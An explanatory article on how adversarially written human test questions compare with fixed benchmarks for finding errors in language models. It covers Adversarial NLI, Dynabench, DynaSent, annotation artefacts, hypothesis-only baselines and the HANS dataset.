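# Adversarial Human-Written Questions and Fixed Benchmarks as Ways to Find Model Failures

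## Fixed test sets and adversarial questions

A machine learning benchmark is a shared test for comparing models. It consists of questions with known answers and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Most benchmarks are fixed test sets, meaning that every model gets the same questions and the answer key never changes. People can also look for weaknesses more directly by working with one particular model, called the target model, and writing new questions they hope it will answer wrongly. Such a question counts as an adversarial question if other people can still answer it correctly. Both methods produce a list of errors and a number, but the two numbers mean different things, and each method can go wrong in its own ways.

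### How a fixed test set works

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four parts of a standard benchmark: a problem to solve, a dataset with separate training and test parts, a measure of success, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by their scores. In MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, the problem is to recognise a handwritten digit in a small greyscale image, and the measure is the share of test images that a model labels correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%. The American defence research agency DARPA made this kind of benchmark the norm in the late 1980s. Researchers had promised the agency translation and object recognition within a few years and had not delivered, so it needed a way to tell whether the work it funded was making progress.

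The meaning of a benchmark score depends on how the benchmark's makers divide their data. They gather all the examples in one effort, then randomly assign them to a training set, from which models learn, and a test set, which should play no role in building a model. Many datasets also have a development set, which researchers use to check their choices along the way. Memorising the training examples doesn't help a model on the test set, but a model that has learned some regularity should do about as well there as on any other examples from the same source.

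Statisticians know this as the holdout method. Write $f$ for the model, $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the $n$ test questions and their correct answers, and $\ell$ for a function that equals 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. The error on the test set is then

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Researchers want to know the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average over everything the same source could have produced. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the test error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the test data are independent of the model, the questions are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. For a model with true accuracy $p$, the score on $n$ independent questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points on 10,000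 questions and almost a full point on 1,000, so a half-point lead on a small test may be luck.

Keeping the test data independent of the models is harder. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out that under statistical theory, test sets should be locked in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet for everyone to use.

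### The two tasks behind most of the experiments

Most experiments comparing fixed and adversarial tests have used one of two language tasks. In the first, natural language inference, a model receives a passage (the premise) and a statement (the hypothesis) and predicts whether the passage entails the statement, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral").

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), the first large dataset for natural language inference. About 2,500 crowdworkers saw photograph captions without the photographs. For each caption, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field",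 the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch", in that order. The corpus has 570,152 pairs, including 10,000 in the development set and 10,000 in the test set. Four more people labelled every pair in those two sets, and a pair received a final label if at least three of the five people, including the original writer, agreed on it. About 2% of the pairs had no agreed label.

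SNLI's photo captions make for short, concrete sentences, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected 433,000 pairs in the same way from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, travel guides and the report of the 9/11 Commission. Only five of the genres appear in the training data of this Multi-Genre corpus, MNLI. The test data has a "matched" half from those five genres and a "mismatched" half from the other five, which makes it possible to check how much test data can differ from the training data before accuracy drops. ESIM, one of the strongest models of the time, was trained on MNLI and scored 72.3% on the matched genres and 72.1% on the mismatched ones. It scored only 60.7% on SNLI, compared with 86.7% for a version trained on SNLI itself. The holdout argument could not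 have predicted either the tiny loss on new genres such as letters or the large loss on captions, because it covers only data from the same source.

The other task is reading comprehension in which the model answers a question by marking a span of the passage. Its standard dataset is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which contains 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. One passage explains that precipitation is condensed water vapour that falls under gravity, and the correct answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". The usual score, F1, measures how much the words in the model's span overlap with those in a person's. Rajpurkar and colleagues split the data at random by article, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing. Splitting by question would have given a model that trained on some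 questions about a paragraph an advantage on the rest, because questions about the same paragraph are not independent.

The people who wrote these three datasets had no model to test their examples against. SQuAD's instructions encouraged workers to ask hard questions, but the workers decided for themselves how hard to make them.

### Two separate choices

An adversarial question is hard for a particular model. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a passage and a label, and showed them how the target model responded to each statement they wrote. One passage was a news item about a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The writer stated that the crowd believed they knew the name of the goose. That follows from the passage, and two other people confirmed it, but the model answered "neutral". The writer guessed that the word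 "believed" had caused the error.

Researchers often call tests of this sort "dynamic" and contrast them with "static" benchmarks. These terms conflate whether people write the questions to make a model fail with whether the organisers keep updating the set. The two choices are independent.

LiveBench replaces its questions regularly, but nobody writes them by trying them on a model until it fails. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark to limit contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The questions are based on material from recent mathematics competitions, news articles, scientific abstracts and datasets, and each has an objectively correct answer. The organisers replace about a sixth of the set each month, so all of it changes in roughly half a year, and they keep new questions private for the first month. Current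 models have some influence on the set, because the organisers retire the easiest tasks first as well as the oldest. The benchmark was still running in 2026, when *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, used its results for 58 models.

*Dynabench* (2021), by Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, describes a web platform that combines the two choices. People write questions meant to make current models fail, and as models improve, newer ones replace them as targets.

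| | Written without a target model | Written against a target model |
|---|---|---|
| Set stays the same | SQuAD | Adversarial NLI, as published |
| Organisers renew the set | LiveBench | Dynabench, while it is collecting |

Adversarial NLI is in the upper row because it was published as a fixed test set, with 162,865 training examples, 3,200 for development and 3,200 for testing. Nie and colleagues presented their procedure as a "moving post", in contrast to static benchmarks that eventually saturate, but they ran it for three rounds and then published the results. Any adversarial set becomes a fixed test set once it is published. The questions in Adversarial NLI show what defeated certain models from 2019, and the people who wrote them never saw the later models that are tested on them. For those later models, "adversarial" describes how the questions were written rather than their relation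 to the model being tested. Later models can also train on the published questions or overfit to them, as they can with SQuAD.

When a test is renewed, scores from different dates can no longer be compared. Kiela and colleagues reply that researchers already accept this. The yearly machine translation contest WMT uses new test data each time, and nobody compares a score from 2016 with one from 2014. LiveBench is also, in practice, a series of fixed tests. Each release has a fixed set of tasks, so scores can be compared within a release, as Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page explains.

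### Where adversarial testing came from

The idea of having people look for a model's mistakes began with *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011), which considered a firm that uses a classifier to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains any. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of pages of either kind, then in a random sample of 20,000 pages it will miss about one of the roughly 20 with hate speech. To find that page, inspectors have to read all 20,000 and sort through some 1,000 false alarms. Random sampling gives a fair estimate of the error rate, but it is a very slow way to find the errors that matter. So Attenberg and colleagues paid people to search the web for pages that the classifier would get wrong, with larger bonuses for mistakes the classifier made more confidently. The participants looked for existing pages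 and did not write new ones.

The contest *Build It Break It, The Language Edition*, modelled on one from computer security, introduced adversarial examples written by people. In *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) objected to testing language systems only on data that look like the training data. In such tests, a construction that is rare in the data hardly affects the score, so a system can ignore negation, for example, and lose few points. In their contest, "builders" submitted systems and "breakers" tried to find the systems' limits with minimal pairs. A breaker took a sentence such as "I love this movie!" and changed it slightly, for instance to "I'm mad for this movie!", which is just as positive but contains a word that a crude system may count as negative. The breaker succeeded if the system judged one sentence correctly and the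 other wrongly, because the small difference between them then pointed to the cause. Breakers could see the systems' answers to other sentences beforehand, but not the answers to their own until the scoring.

The question writers for Adversarial NLI worked with a model in the loop, meaning they saw the target model's answer to each question as they wrote. After each round of writing and checking, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model, partly on the new questions, and had the writers try to fool that one. This repeated cycle is called dynamic adversarial collection.

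Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench in September 2020 to do the same at a larger scale. The public site started with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. The engineering consortium MLCommons later took over its development, and by then Dynabench had more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 contributed examples.

Meta AI's *DynaBench* page bases its case for the platform on four complaints about fixed test sets: they saturate quickly, models can overfit to them, they contain artefacts, and their metrics are unclear or imperfect.

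A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), the post that announced the platform, reports that researchers took about 18 years to reach human-level scores on MNIST, about six to surpass them on the image benchmark ImageNet, and only about one to surpass them on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks. Nie and colleagues put the MNIST figure closer to 15 years, which hardly changes the trend.

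An artefact is an accidental pattern in a dataset that predicts the answer without the skill the test is for. The post gave two examples. A model can do well on SNLI from the hypothesis alone, without the premise, and in a popular test of questions about pictures the answer to "how many" is frequently "2". Replacing the old questions with new ones would not fix this, because new writers following SNLI's old instructions would presumably leave the same patterns. But a writer trying to beat a model that always answers "2" would obviously start with questions that have a different answer.

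Overfitting here means improvement on one test that does not carry over to new questions of the same kind. A random split protects against a model that memorises its training examples, but much less against a research community that tries one idea after another on the same public test set and keeps whatever raises the score. The launch post warned of this danger but did not measure it. The danger comes from keeping a test set unchanged, so a test that replaces its questions, such as LiveBench, can address it without an adversary.

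The last complaint was that the scores were misleading. Models had scored above the human figure on SQuAD and other benchmarks, but Kiela and colleagues observed that the same models still failed on simple examples and in ordinary use. Part of the problem was the human figure itself. Rajpurkar and colleagues had calculated SQuAD's figure, an F1 of 86.8%, from how well crowdworkers' answers agreed with each other, so a model could exceed it without reading better than a careful person. Meta AI proposed instead to measure how often a model makes mistakes when people interact with it. Dynabench measures something narrower, because its users are trying to make the model fail, and Kiela and colleagues conceded that questions written for this purpose may differ from those a model would otherwise receive.

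## How adversarial questions are written and checked

Nie and colleagues recruited the writers for Adversarial NLI on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each job came with a passage and a target label, and the writer had to supply a statement that fitted the label. The instructions avoided technical terms and asked for a statement that was "definitely correct" given the passage, "definitely incorrect", or neither. After each attempt, the writer saw the probability that the target model gave to each label, which showed how close the statement had come to fooling the model. If the model chose the right label, the writer tried again with a new statement, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in the later two. Once the model chose a wrong label, the writer explained what they thought had misled it, and the job ended.

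According to one passage in the second round, people use melee weapons in hand-to-hand combat and ranged weapons at a distance. The writer had to contradict the passage and wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The model answered "entailment", perhaps because half of the statement is true and most of its words appear in the passage. Other people then checked the writer's label. One agreed that the statement contradicted the passage, another chose "neutral", and a third agreed with the writer, which confirmed the label. The statement about the goose on the rugby pitch needed only two checkers, because both agreed with the writer.

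If the checkers agreed on a label different from the writer's, they overruled the writer. If no two people agreed, Nie and colleagues discarded the statement. A verified error is a statement for which at least two checkers chose the writer's label and the model did not.

A label can be debatable even when the writer and two checkers agree on it. In one story from the third round, a man called Greg gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing. The writer labeled the statement that he gave some of it a "contradiction", and both checkers agreed. The model answered "entailment", which is correct in standard logic because anyone who gives all of something also gives some of it. A linguist reviewed 500 development examples from each round and found that 3% to 4% seemed ambiguous or had a debatable label. Individual checkers agreed with the writer's label about 84% to 86% of the time,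 a rate similar to those for SNLI and MNLI.

Some labels also go out of date. One writer wrote that *Toolbox Murders* was both 41 and 15 years old. That was true in 2019, because there are two films of that name, from 1978 and 2004. The published label is still "entailment", although the films are now 48 and 22.

### What goes into the test set

Nie and colleagues built the development and test sets entirely from verified errors. The training set included some verified errors, along with the statements on which checkers had overruled the writer and all the statements the model had labelled correctly. Nobody checked the labels of the statements the model got right.

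As a result, the target model got more than four-fifths of the training statements right. Over the three rounds, 9.52% of the statements, or about 16,000, were verified errors, and 6,400 of those went into the development and test sets. That leaves at most about 10,000 verified errors among the 162,865 training examples. When Nie and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, verified errors were much more useful than unverified examples. In the later rounds, a model trained on unverified examples did no better than guessing.

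The test set contains only questions that the target model answered wrongly, so the model's score on it does not measure how often people can fool the model. The first round's target scores 0% on that round's test set by construction, even though more than four in five of the writers' attempts against it failed to produce a verified error.

Nie and colleagues also reserved some writers for the test set, so nothing these people wrote appears in the training data. People who write many statements fall into habits, and a model can learn one person's habits instead of the task. To check for this, Nie and colleagues compared accuracy on the reserved writers' statements with accuracy on the whole test set, and called the difference negligible.

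The Adversarial NLI results suggest that models learned a little about how particular people write, though most of their improvement carried over to the reserved writers, whose statements were kept out of training. Before any training on Adversarial NLI, a model trained only on SNLI and MNLI scored about the same on the whole test set (31.1%) as on the reserved writers' statements (31.4%). After training on all three rounds, the same kind of model scored 53.7% and 49.7%, and two other models showed gaps of about 3 and 5 points. The whole test set includes the reserved writers' statements, so the gap between reserved writers and the rest must be somewhat larger.

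### Results by round

The verified error rate is the share of submitted statements that the model got wrong and whose label the checkers confirmed:

$$\text{verified error rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i v_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of statements, $e_i$ is 1 if the model's answer differed from the writer's label on statement $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $v_i$ is 1 if the checkers confirmed that label and 0 otherwise. Failed attempts count towards $N$. If a writer fools the model on the fourth try and the checkers confirm the label, those four statements include one verified error, a rate of 25%. The rate depends on the writers' skill and persistence as well as on the model. Nie and colleagues say the rate measures model quality only if the writers' skill and the passages' difficulty stay the same.

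The first round targeted BERT, a Google language model that Nie and colleagues had trained on SNLI and MNLI. For the second round they switched to RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same type from Facebook, and trained it on the same data plus the first round's statements and FEVER, a collection of factual claims paired with evidence. For the third round they also added the second round's statements.

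| Round | Passages | Errors before checking | Verified error rate | Mean tries | Mean time per verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wikipedia | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | Wikipedia | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 | Several genres | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |
| 3, Wikipedia part | Wikipedia | 14.79% | 6.92% | 7.4 | 337 seconds |

Checkers confirmed about 62% of the apparent errors in the first round and about 49% in the other two. Without this checking, the error rate in the later rounds would have looked about twice as high. A stronger model makes fewer real mistakes, so wrongly labelled and debatable statements make up a larger share of its apparent errors.

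The verified error rate fell by more than half from the first round to the second. The better model probably explains much of the drop, but the limit on tries also rose from 5 to 10. A passage on which a writer never succeeds could now add up to ten failed tries to $N$ instead of five, which lowers the rate even if the model hasn't improved.

In the third round the rate rose slightly, from 8.07% to 8.60%, because the passages changed. The first two rounds used only short Wikipedia passages. The third added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides and some longer texts. On Wikipedia passages alone, the fairest comparison with the second round, the rate fell to 6.92%, an improvement hidden by the overall rate. The rate on everything else, calculated from the published counts, was about 9%. By then the target model had trained on two rounds of attacks based on Wikipedia and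 none based on the new genres, so it had become harder to fool mainly on the kind of passage people had already used to attack it.

Accuracy on the three test sets shows how other models did on the same statements. The labels are balanced, so guessing gives about 33%.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (target in round 1) | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
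| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| RoBERTa (target in round 2) | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| RoBERTa (target in round 3) | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
| RoBERTa | All of these and round 3 | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| BERT | All of these and round 3 | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | All of these and round 3 | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |

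RoBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, lacked many of the weaknesses that writers found in BERT. It got nearly half of the first round's test set right without training on any adversarial statements. XLNet, another model of the same period, did worse than RoBERTa on the round aimed at BERT but better on the two rounds aimed at RoBERTa. All of these models scored far higher on ordinary data, and the third round's target model got 92.9% on SNLI.

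### Design choices that change the questions

The choice of passage influences what people write. In the linguist's sample, 38% of the first round's examples and 32% of the second's depended on numbers or quantities, mostly dates and ages. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and writers used them. In the third round, which used mixed passages, that share fell to 10% or 17% (Nie and colleagues give both figures), and examples that depended on word meanings or wordplay became more common.

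Pay also affects what people write. Nie and colleagues raised the basic rate as the rounds got harder and added a bonus for each model error the checkers confirmed. If they had paid for every disagreement with the model, writers could have earned money most easily by writing a true statement and calling it false.

A writer who faces the same model for hours can find one odd weakness and exploit it repeatedly. To prevent this, Nie and colleagues trained several versions of RoBERTa from different random starting points for the second and third rounds, and picked one at random for each attempt. Because a statement had to fool only the version it was tested on, the target models in those rounds score above zero on their own test sets. They still score only about 20%, well below guessing, so a statement that fooled one version usually fooled the others. Varying the random start guards against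 the quirks of a single version, but not against weaknesses that all RoBERTa models share.

Repetition can also come from the writers themselves. Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DynaSent*, asked people to fool a model that classifies sentences as positive, negative or neutral. In one pilot, people wrote sentences from scratch. In another, each person saw a real sentence from a Yelp review and could edit it. Many of those who started from scratch discovered the same trick of reporting someone else's opinion and adding that it was mistaken, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". Dozens of their sentences follow this pattern, and some people repeatedly used tricks of their own.

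The edited sentences were longer and had a more varied vocabulary than those written from scratch. To control for length, Potts and colleagues drew 100 sentences from each pilot, took five words from each sentence and counted the distinct words, repeating this 500 times. The edited sentences still had a much larger vocabulary, closer to that of real reviews. Nearly everyone given a sentence to edit used some of it, and almost no one submitted it unchanged. The comparison covered variety and naturalness, not how often each method fooled the model, and the sentences are natural only in the sense that they resemble online reviews. Potts and colleagues used editing for the rest of the project and kept the sentences written from scratch out of their development and test sets.

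*DynaSent* also built its sets differently from Adversarial NLI. Five people labelled each sentence, and at least four had to agree. The test set mixes sentences that the target model got right and wrong so that the model scores exactly at chance. The target models' scores of 33% on *DynaSent* and 0% on Adversarial NLI's first round therefore both depend on which examples the test makers chose to keep.

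### Showing writers what the model relies on

A writer can see from the model's probabilities whether an attempt is working, but not why. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) introduced an interface that also highlights the words behind the model's answer. Its writers came from Quizbowl, a trivia competition in which a moderator reads out a paragraph of clues, hardest first, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. This format suits adversarial writing because a question can partly succeed. The later the model gets the answer, the better the writer has done.

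As the writer types, the interface shows the model's five best guesses and the point in the question at which it first has the right answer. One target was a search system that matches the question against stored text, and for this the interface highlights the matching words. The other was a neural network, for which Wallace and colleagues estimated how much the model's confidence would drop if a word were missing. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, $\boldsymbol{v}_i$. If $f$ is the model's score for its answer, the importance of word $i$ is approximately

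$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \boldsymbol{v}_i} \cdot \boldsymbol{v}_i$$

This method multiplies each number in the word's vector by the rate at which the score changes with that number. It is a quick substitute for deleting each word in turn and rerunning the model.

Wallace and colleagues give the example of a question about Johannes Brahms. The writer first says that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed this composer the pieces on which he based his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*, and the system answers correctly almost at once. The writer sees that Pohl's name appears in the Wikipedia article on Brahms, so the next version describes Pohl as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein without naming him. The system then answers Chopin. It gets the answer right when the writer adds the name of the *Variations*, but wrong again when the writer gives that title in German. Both changes would make little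 difference to a player who knows the music.

In all, 115 people wrote 1,213 questions. Wallace and colleagues tested a sample on human players, mixing 60 adversarial questions with 60 from a high school national championship, rather than asking checkers to confirm each answer. The players got 89.7% of the adversarial questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also answered the adversarial questions earlier, with 41.6% of the text remaining, compared with 28.3% for the ordinary ones. This is a stronger check than agreement on a label because it shows that the adversarial questions were not simply harder for everyone.

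There is less evidence that the highlights themselves helped. In the editing logs, some writers succeeded after removing highlighted words. One writer, working on a question about conic sections, replaced a phrase containing "ellipse" and "parabola" with a formula, and the search system then answered "sphere". Another writer kept changing the highlighted words, failed to fool the neural network and gave up. In interviews, several writers said it was most useful to learn which clues were already common in old questions. But Wallace and colleagues did not have a comparison group write without highlights, so the size of the effect is unknown.

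The highlights probably also influenced the kind of question people wrote, because they showed which familiar words gave the answer away. In a sample of 100 questions, 38% reworded a familiar clue and 26% used a clue the models had never seen, both obvious ways to avoid those words.

### Dynabench as a platform

Dynabench offered many of these features on one website. On the page Kiela and colleagues describe, a user writes an example, sees the target model's probabilities and can press "inspect model" to see how much each word contributed. The user can then explain why the intended answer is right and why the model might have failed. Other people check the examples that fooled the model. A research team can collect examples from volunteers on the public site or connect the system to paid workers on Mechanical Turk.

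The four original tasks used this set-up differently. The natural language inference task continued from the three rounds of Adversarial NLI with a fourth. This round had two models of different architectures as joint targets, in case writers were learning only RoBERTa's weaknesses. The question answering task started with data from an earlier study, "Beat the AI". Since a model can mark a slightly different span of text and still be right, the system counted an answer as wrong only if its words overlapped too little with the writer's. For hate speech, the organisers trained and supported their own analysts instead of hiring crowdworkers. In the later rounds, the analysts also changed about half of their entries just enough to reverse the correct label, much like the minimal pairs of the 2017 "breakers".

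| Task | Rounds | Examples | Verified error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

Kiela and colleagues took these rates as proof that language processing was "far from solved", but warned that differences in interfaces and target models make the tasks hard to compare. Two of the figures are also doubtful. Adversarial NLI supplies 169,265 of the 170,294 inference examples, and its verified error rate was 9.52%. Even if all the other 1,029 examples were verified errors, the overall rate would be only about 10%, so the 33.24% given for inference may describe the fourth round alone.

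The sentiment figure has a different problem. Potts and colleagues report that workers fooled the model about 19% of the time, in a round with the same number of sentences, 19,975. The difference may come from sentences that checkers judged to be a mixture of positive and negative, which made up 17% of the round. The model had no "mixed" label to choose, so counting all of these as errors would bring the rate close to 35%. If that is the explanation, almost half of the reported failures came from the missing label, and a better model with the same three labels would have failed on them too.

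Facebook AI (2021) later announced that outside teams could set up their own tasks on Dynabench, choose the datasets and measures, and use uploaded models as targets for new adversarial questions. Some users wanted only the leaderboard, including the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text. They chose Dynabench because it could keep accepting models after the competition closed (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025).

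Dynabench now belongs to a working group at MLCommons that also runs DataPerf, a project on measuring data quality. The group's aims, listed on MLCommons' undated page *Data-centric ML*, include three new tasks a year, a sustainable source of funding and a plan for managing Dynabench as a product. It is unclear whether the site was still collecting adversarial questions in late 2026. Amazon set September 30, 2026 as the date for permanently closing Mechanical Turk, which supplied the workers for the original experiments, so anyone repeating the Adversarial NLI procedure would have to find writers and checkers elsewhere.

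## Dataset artefacts under each method

SNLI's writers had to produce three sentences for every photo caption, and many of them found quick ways to do it. One writer was given the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". For the sentence that had to be true, the writer counted the people and wrote that there were at least three. For the one that might be true, the writer gave the woman a motive, providing for her family. For the false one, the writer used "not" to deny that she was taking money. All three labels are right. But when thousands of writers make contradictions by adding "not", the word becomes an artefact, a clue to the answer that a model can use to gain points.

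Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced several such habits by counting which words go with which label. Writers often made a true sentence by replacing a specific word with a general one, so "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" point to entailment. Adjectives such as "tall" and "sad" point to neutral, as do reasons and purposes, because an invented detail can be plausible without following from the caption. "Nobody" and "no" point to contradiction. "Sleeping" does too, because a sleeping person can't be doing the activities people do in photographs, as does "cat", probably because many of the photographs show dogs.

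SNLI's instructions may have prompted some of these habits. The example given to writers turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and both words are among the five strongest signs of entailment. Hypothesis length also differs by label. Neutral hypotheses have a median length of nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer, perhaps because many writers just deleted words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word comes from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

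### Why a random split leaves artefacts hidden

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of contradictions and entailments, and "not" occurs in 50% of the contradictions and 5% of the entailments. A rule that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "not", and "entailment" otherwise, gets half of the contradictions and 95% of the entailments right:

$$0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.725$$

More generally, if the word occurs in a share $a$ of contradictions and a share $b$ of entailments, the rule's accuracy is $(1 + a - b)/2$, which depends only on the difference between the two shares. If "not" is equally common in both, the rule scores 50%, which is chance.

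A random split does not change $a$ and $b$. The test questions come from the same writers as the training questions, so apart from chance the word is as unevenly spread in one part as in the other, and the rule scores about 72.5% on both. A researcher who compares the two scores therefore won't detect the problem. The holdout method is still working as intended, because it estimates accuracy on further questions from the same source, which includes the writers' habits. The rule's accuracy falls only on questions from other sources, where "not" is more evenly spread.

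Real artefacts are usually much weaker than this one. None of SNLI's five strongest contradiction words appears in more than 3.2% of contradictions. In a two-label dataset, a word with that frequency would raise the rule's accuracy only to 51.6%, even if it never occurred in an entailment. To score well using artefacts, a model has to combine many small cues, each of which is hard for a person reading the data to notice.

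### Partial-input tests

One way to look for artefacts is to hide part of each question and see how often a model still answers correctly. Gururangan and colleagues did this with fastText, a basic classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text. They trained it on hypotheses without premises. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched genres and 52.3% on the mismatched ones, against a baseline of about 35%.

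*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a small neural network. The network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of them.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI (development set, matched) | Crowdworkers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
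| SPR | Templates about the people and things in a sentence | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | School science questions and their answer options | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Sentences with one word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| Four others | Various | No gain | |

Relative to the score for the most common label, the gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which people wrote the hypotheses. To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often a word $w$ comes with a label $l$:

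$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

In the worked example, $p(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{"not"})$ is $0.25/0.275$, or about 91%. In SNLI, all 52 counted uses of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping".

Automatic methods also leave artefacts. FN+ tests whether a sentence keeps its meaning when one word is replaced. To make the negative examples, a program inserted words that people had rejected as paraphrases, which often produced ungrammatical sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues' model apparently learned to recognise this bad grammar. When they read 50 hypotheses that it had correctly labelled entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it had correctly labelled not entailed.

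The result on SPR is harder to interpret. Its hypotheses state that a person or thing in the premise has some property, such as being sentient. The model scored 86.6% without the premises, while the best published model that had them scored 80.6%. It correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". People would answer the same way because they know what experts and campaigns are. Poliak and colleagues did not call this wrong, since knowledge of the world is part of understanding language, but pointed out that such examples don't test whether a model can use the premise. The same disagreement has come up again over multiple-choice tests of current models.

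A partial-input test shows that a dataset contains cues, but not whether models given the full question use them. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into an Easy part, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a Hard part with the rest. ESIM, the model from the MNLI experiments, scored 92.6% on the Easy part of SNLI and 71.3% on the Hard part. On matched MNLI, it scored 86.2% and 59.3%.

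Most of the models' success came from Easy questions, as Gururangan and colleagues concluded, but mainly because most of the questions are Easy. They make up 67% of SNLI's test set and supply about 72% of ESIM's correct answers. ESIM still got 71.3% of the Hard questions right, more than twice the rate of guessing, even though fastText's cues led to the wrong label on every one of them. So the artefacts inflated the 2018 scores, but the models had also learned to use the premise in some way. Nie and colleagues later reported that RoBERTa scored 84.5% on SNLI's Hard part without any adversarial training.

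### HANS and artefacts that involve the whole question

Hiding the premise from a model cannot reveal a cue that depends on both sentences. For example, if most hypotheses that reuse the premise's words are entailed by the premise, a model can learn to answer "entailment" whenever the words match, but it needs both sentences to detect the match.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models had learned three rules of this kind. The broadest is that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words, so that "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor". A narrower rule is that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The narrowest is that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit it contains, so that "If the artist slept, the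 actor ran" would entail "The artist slept", which it doesn't.

These rules work well on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples that support the word-matching rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. The two narrower rules are right about 95% of the time. A model may learn little even from the exceptions, because 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. It can learn those as a special case and keep the rule for everything else.

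To test for the rules, McCoy and colleagues built a dataset called HANS from sentence templates. Each rule has five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 examples per template and 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any combination, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis merely for being odd. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each grammatical pattern the test requires, so that a model could not fail just because a construction was new to it.

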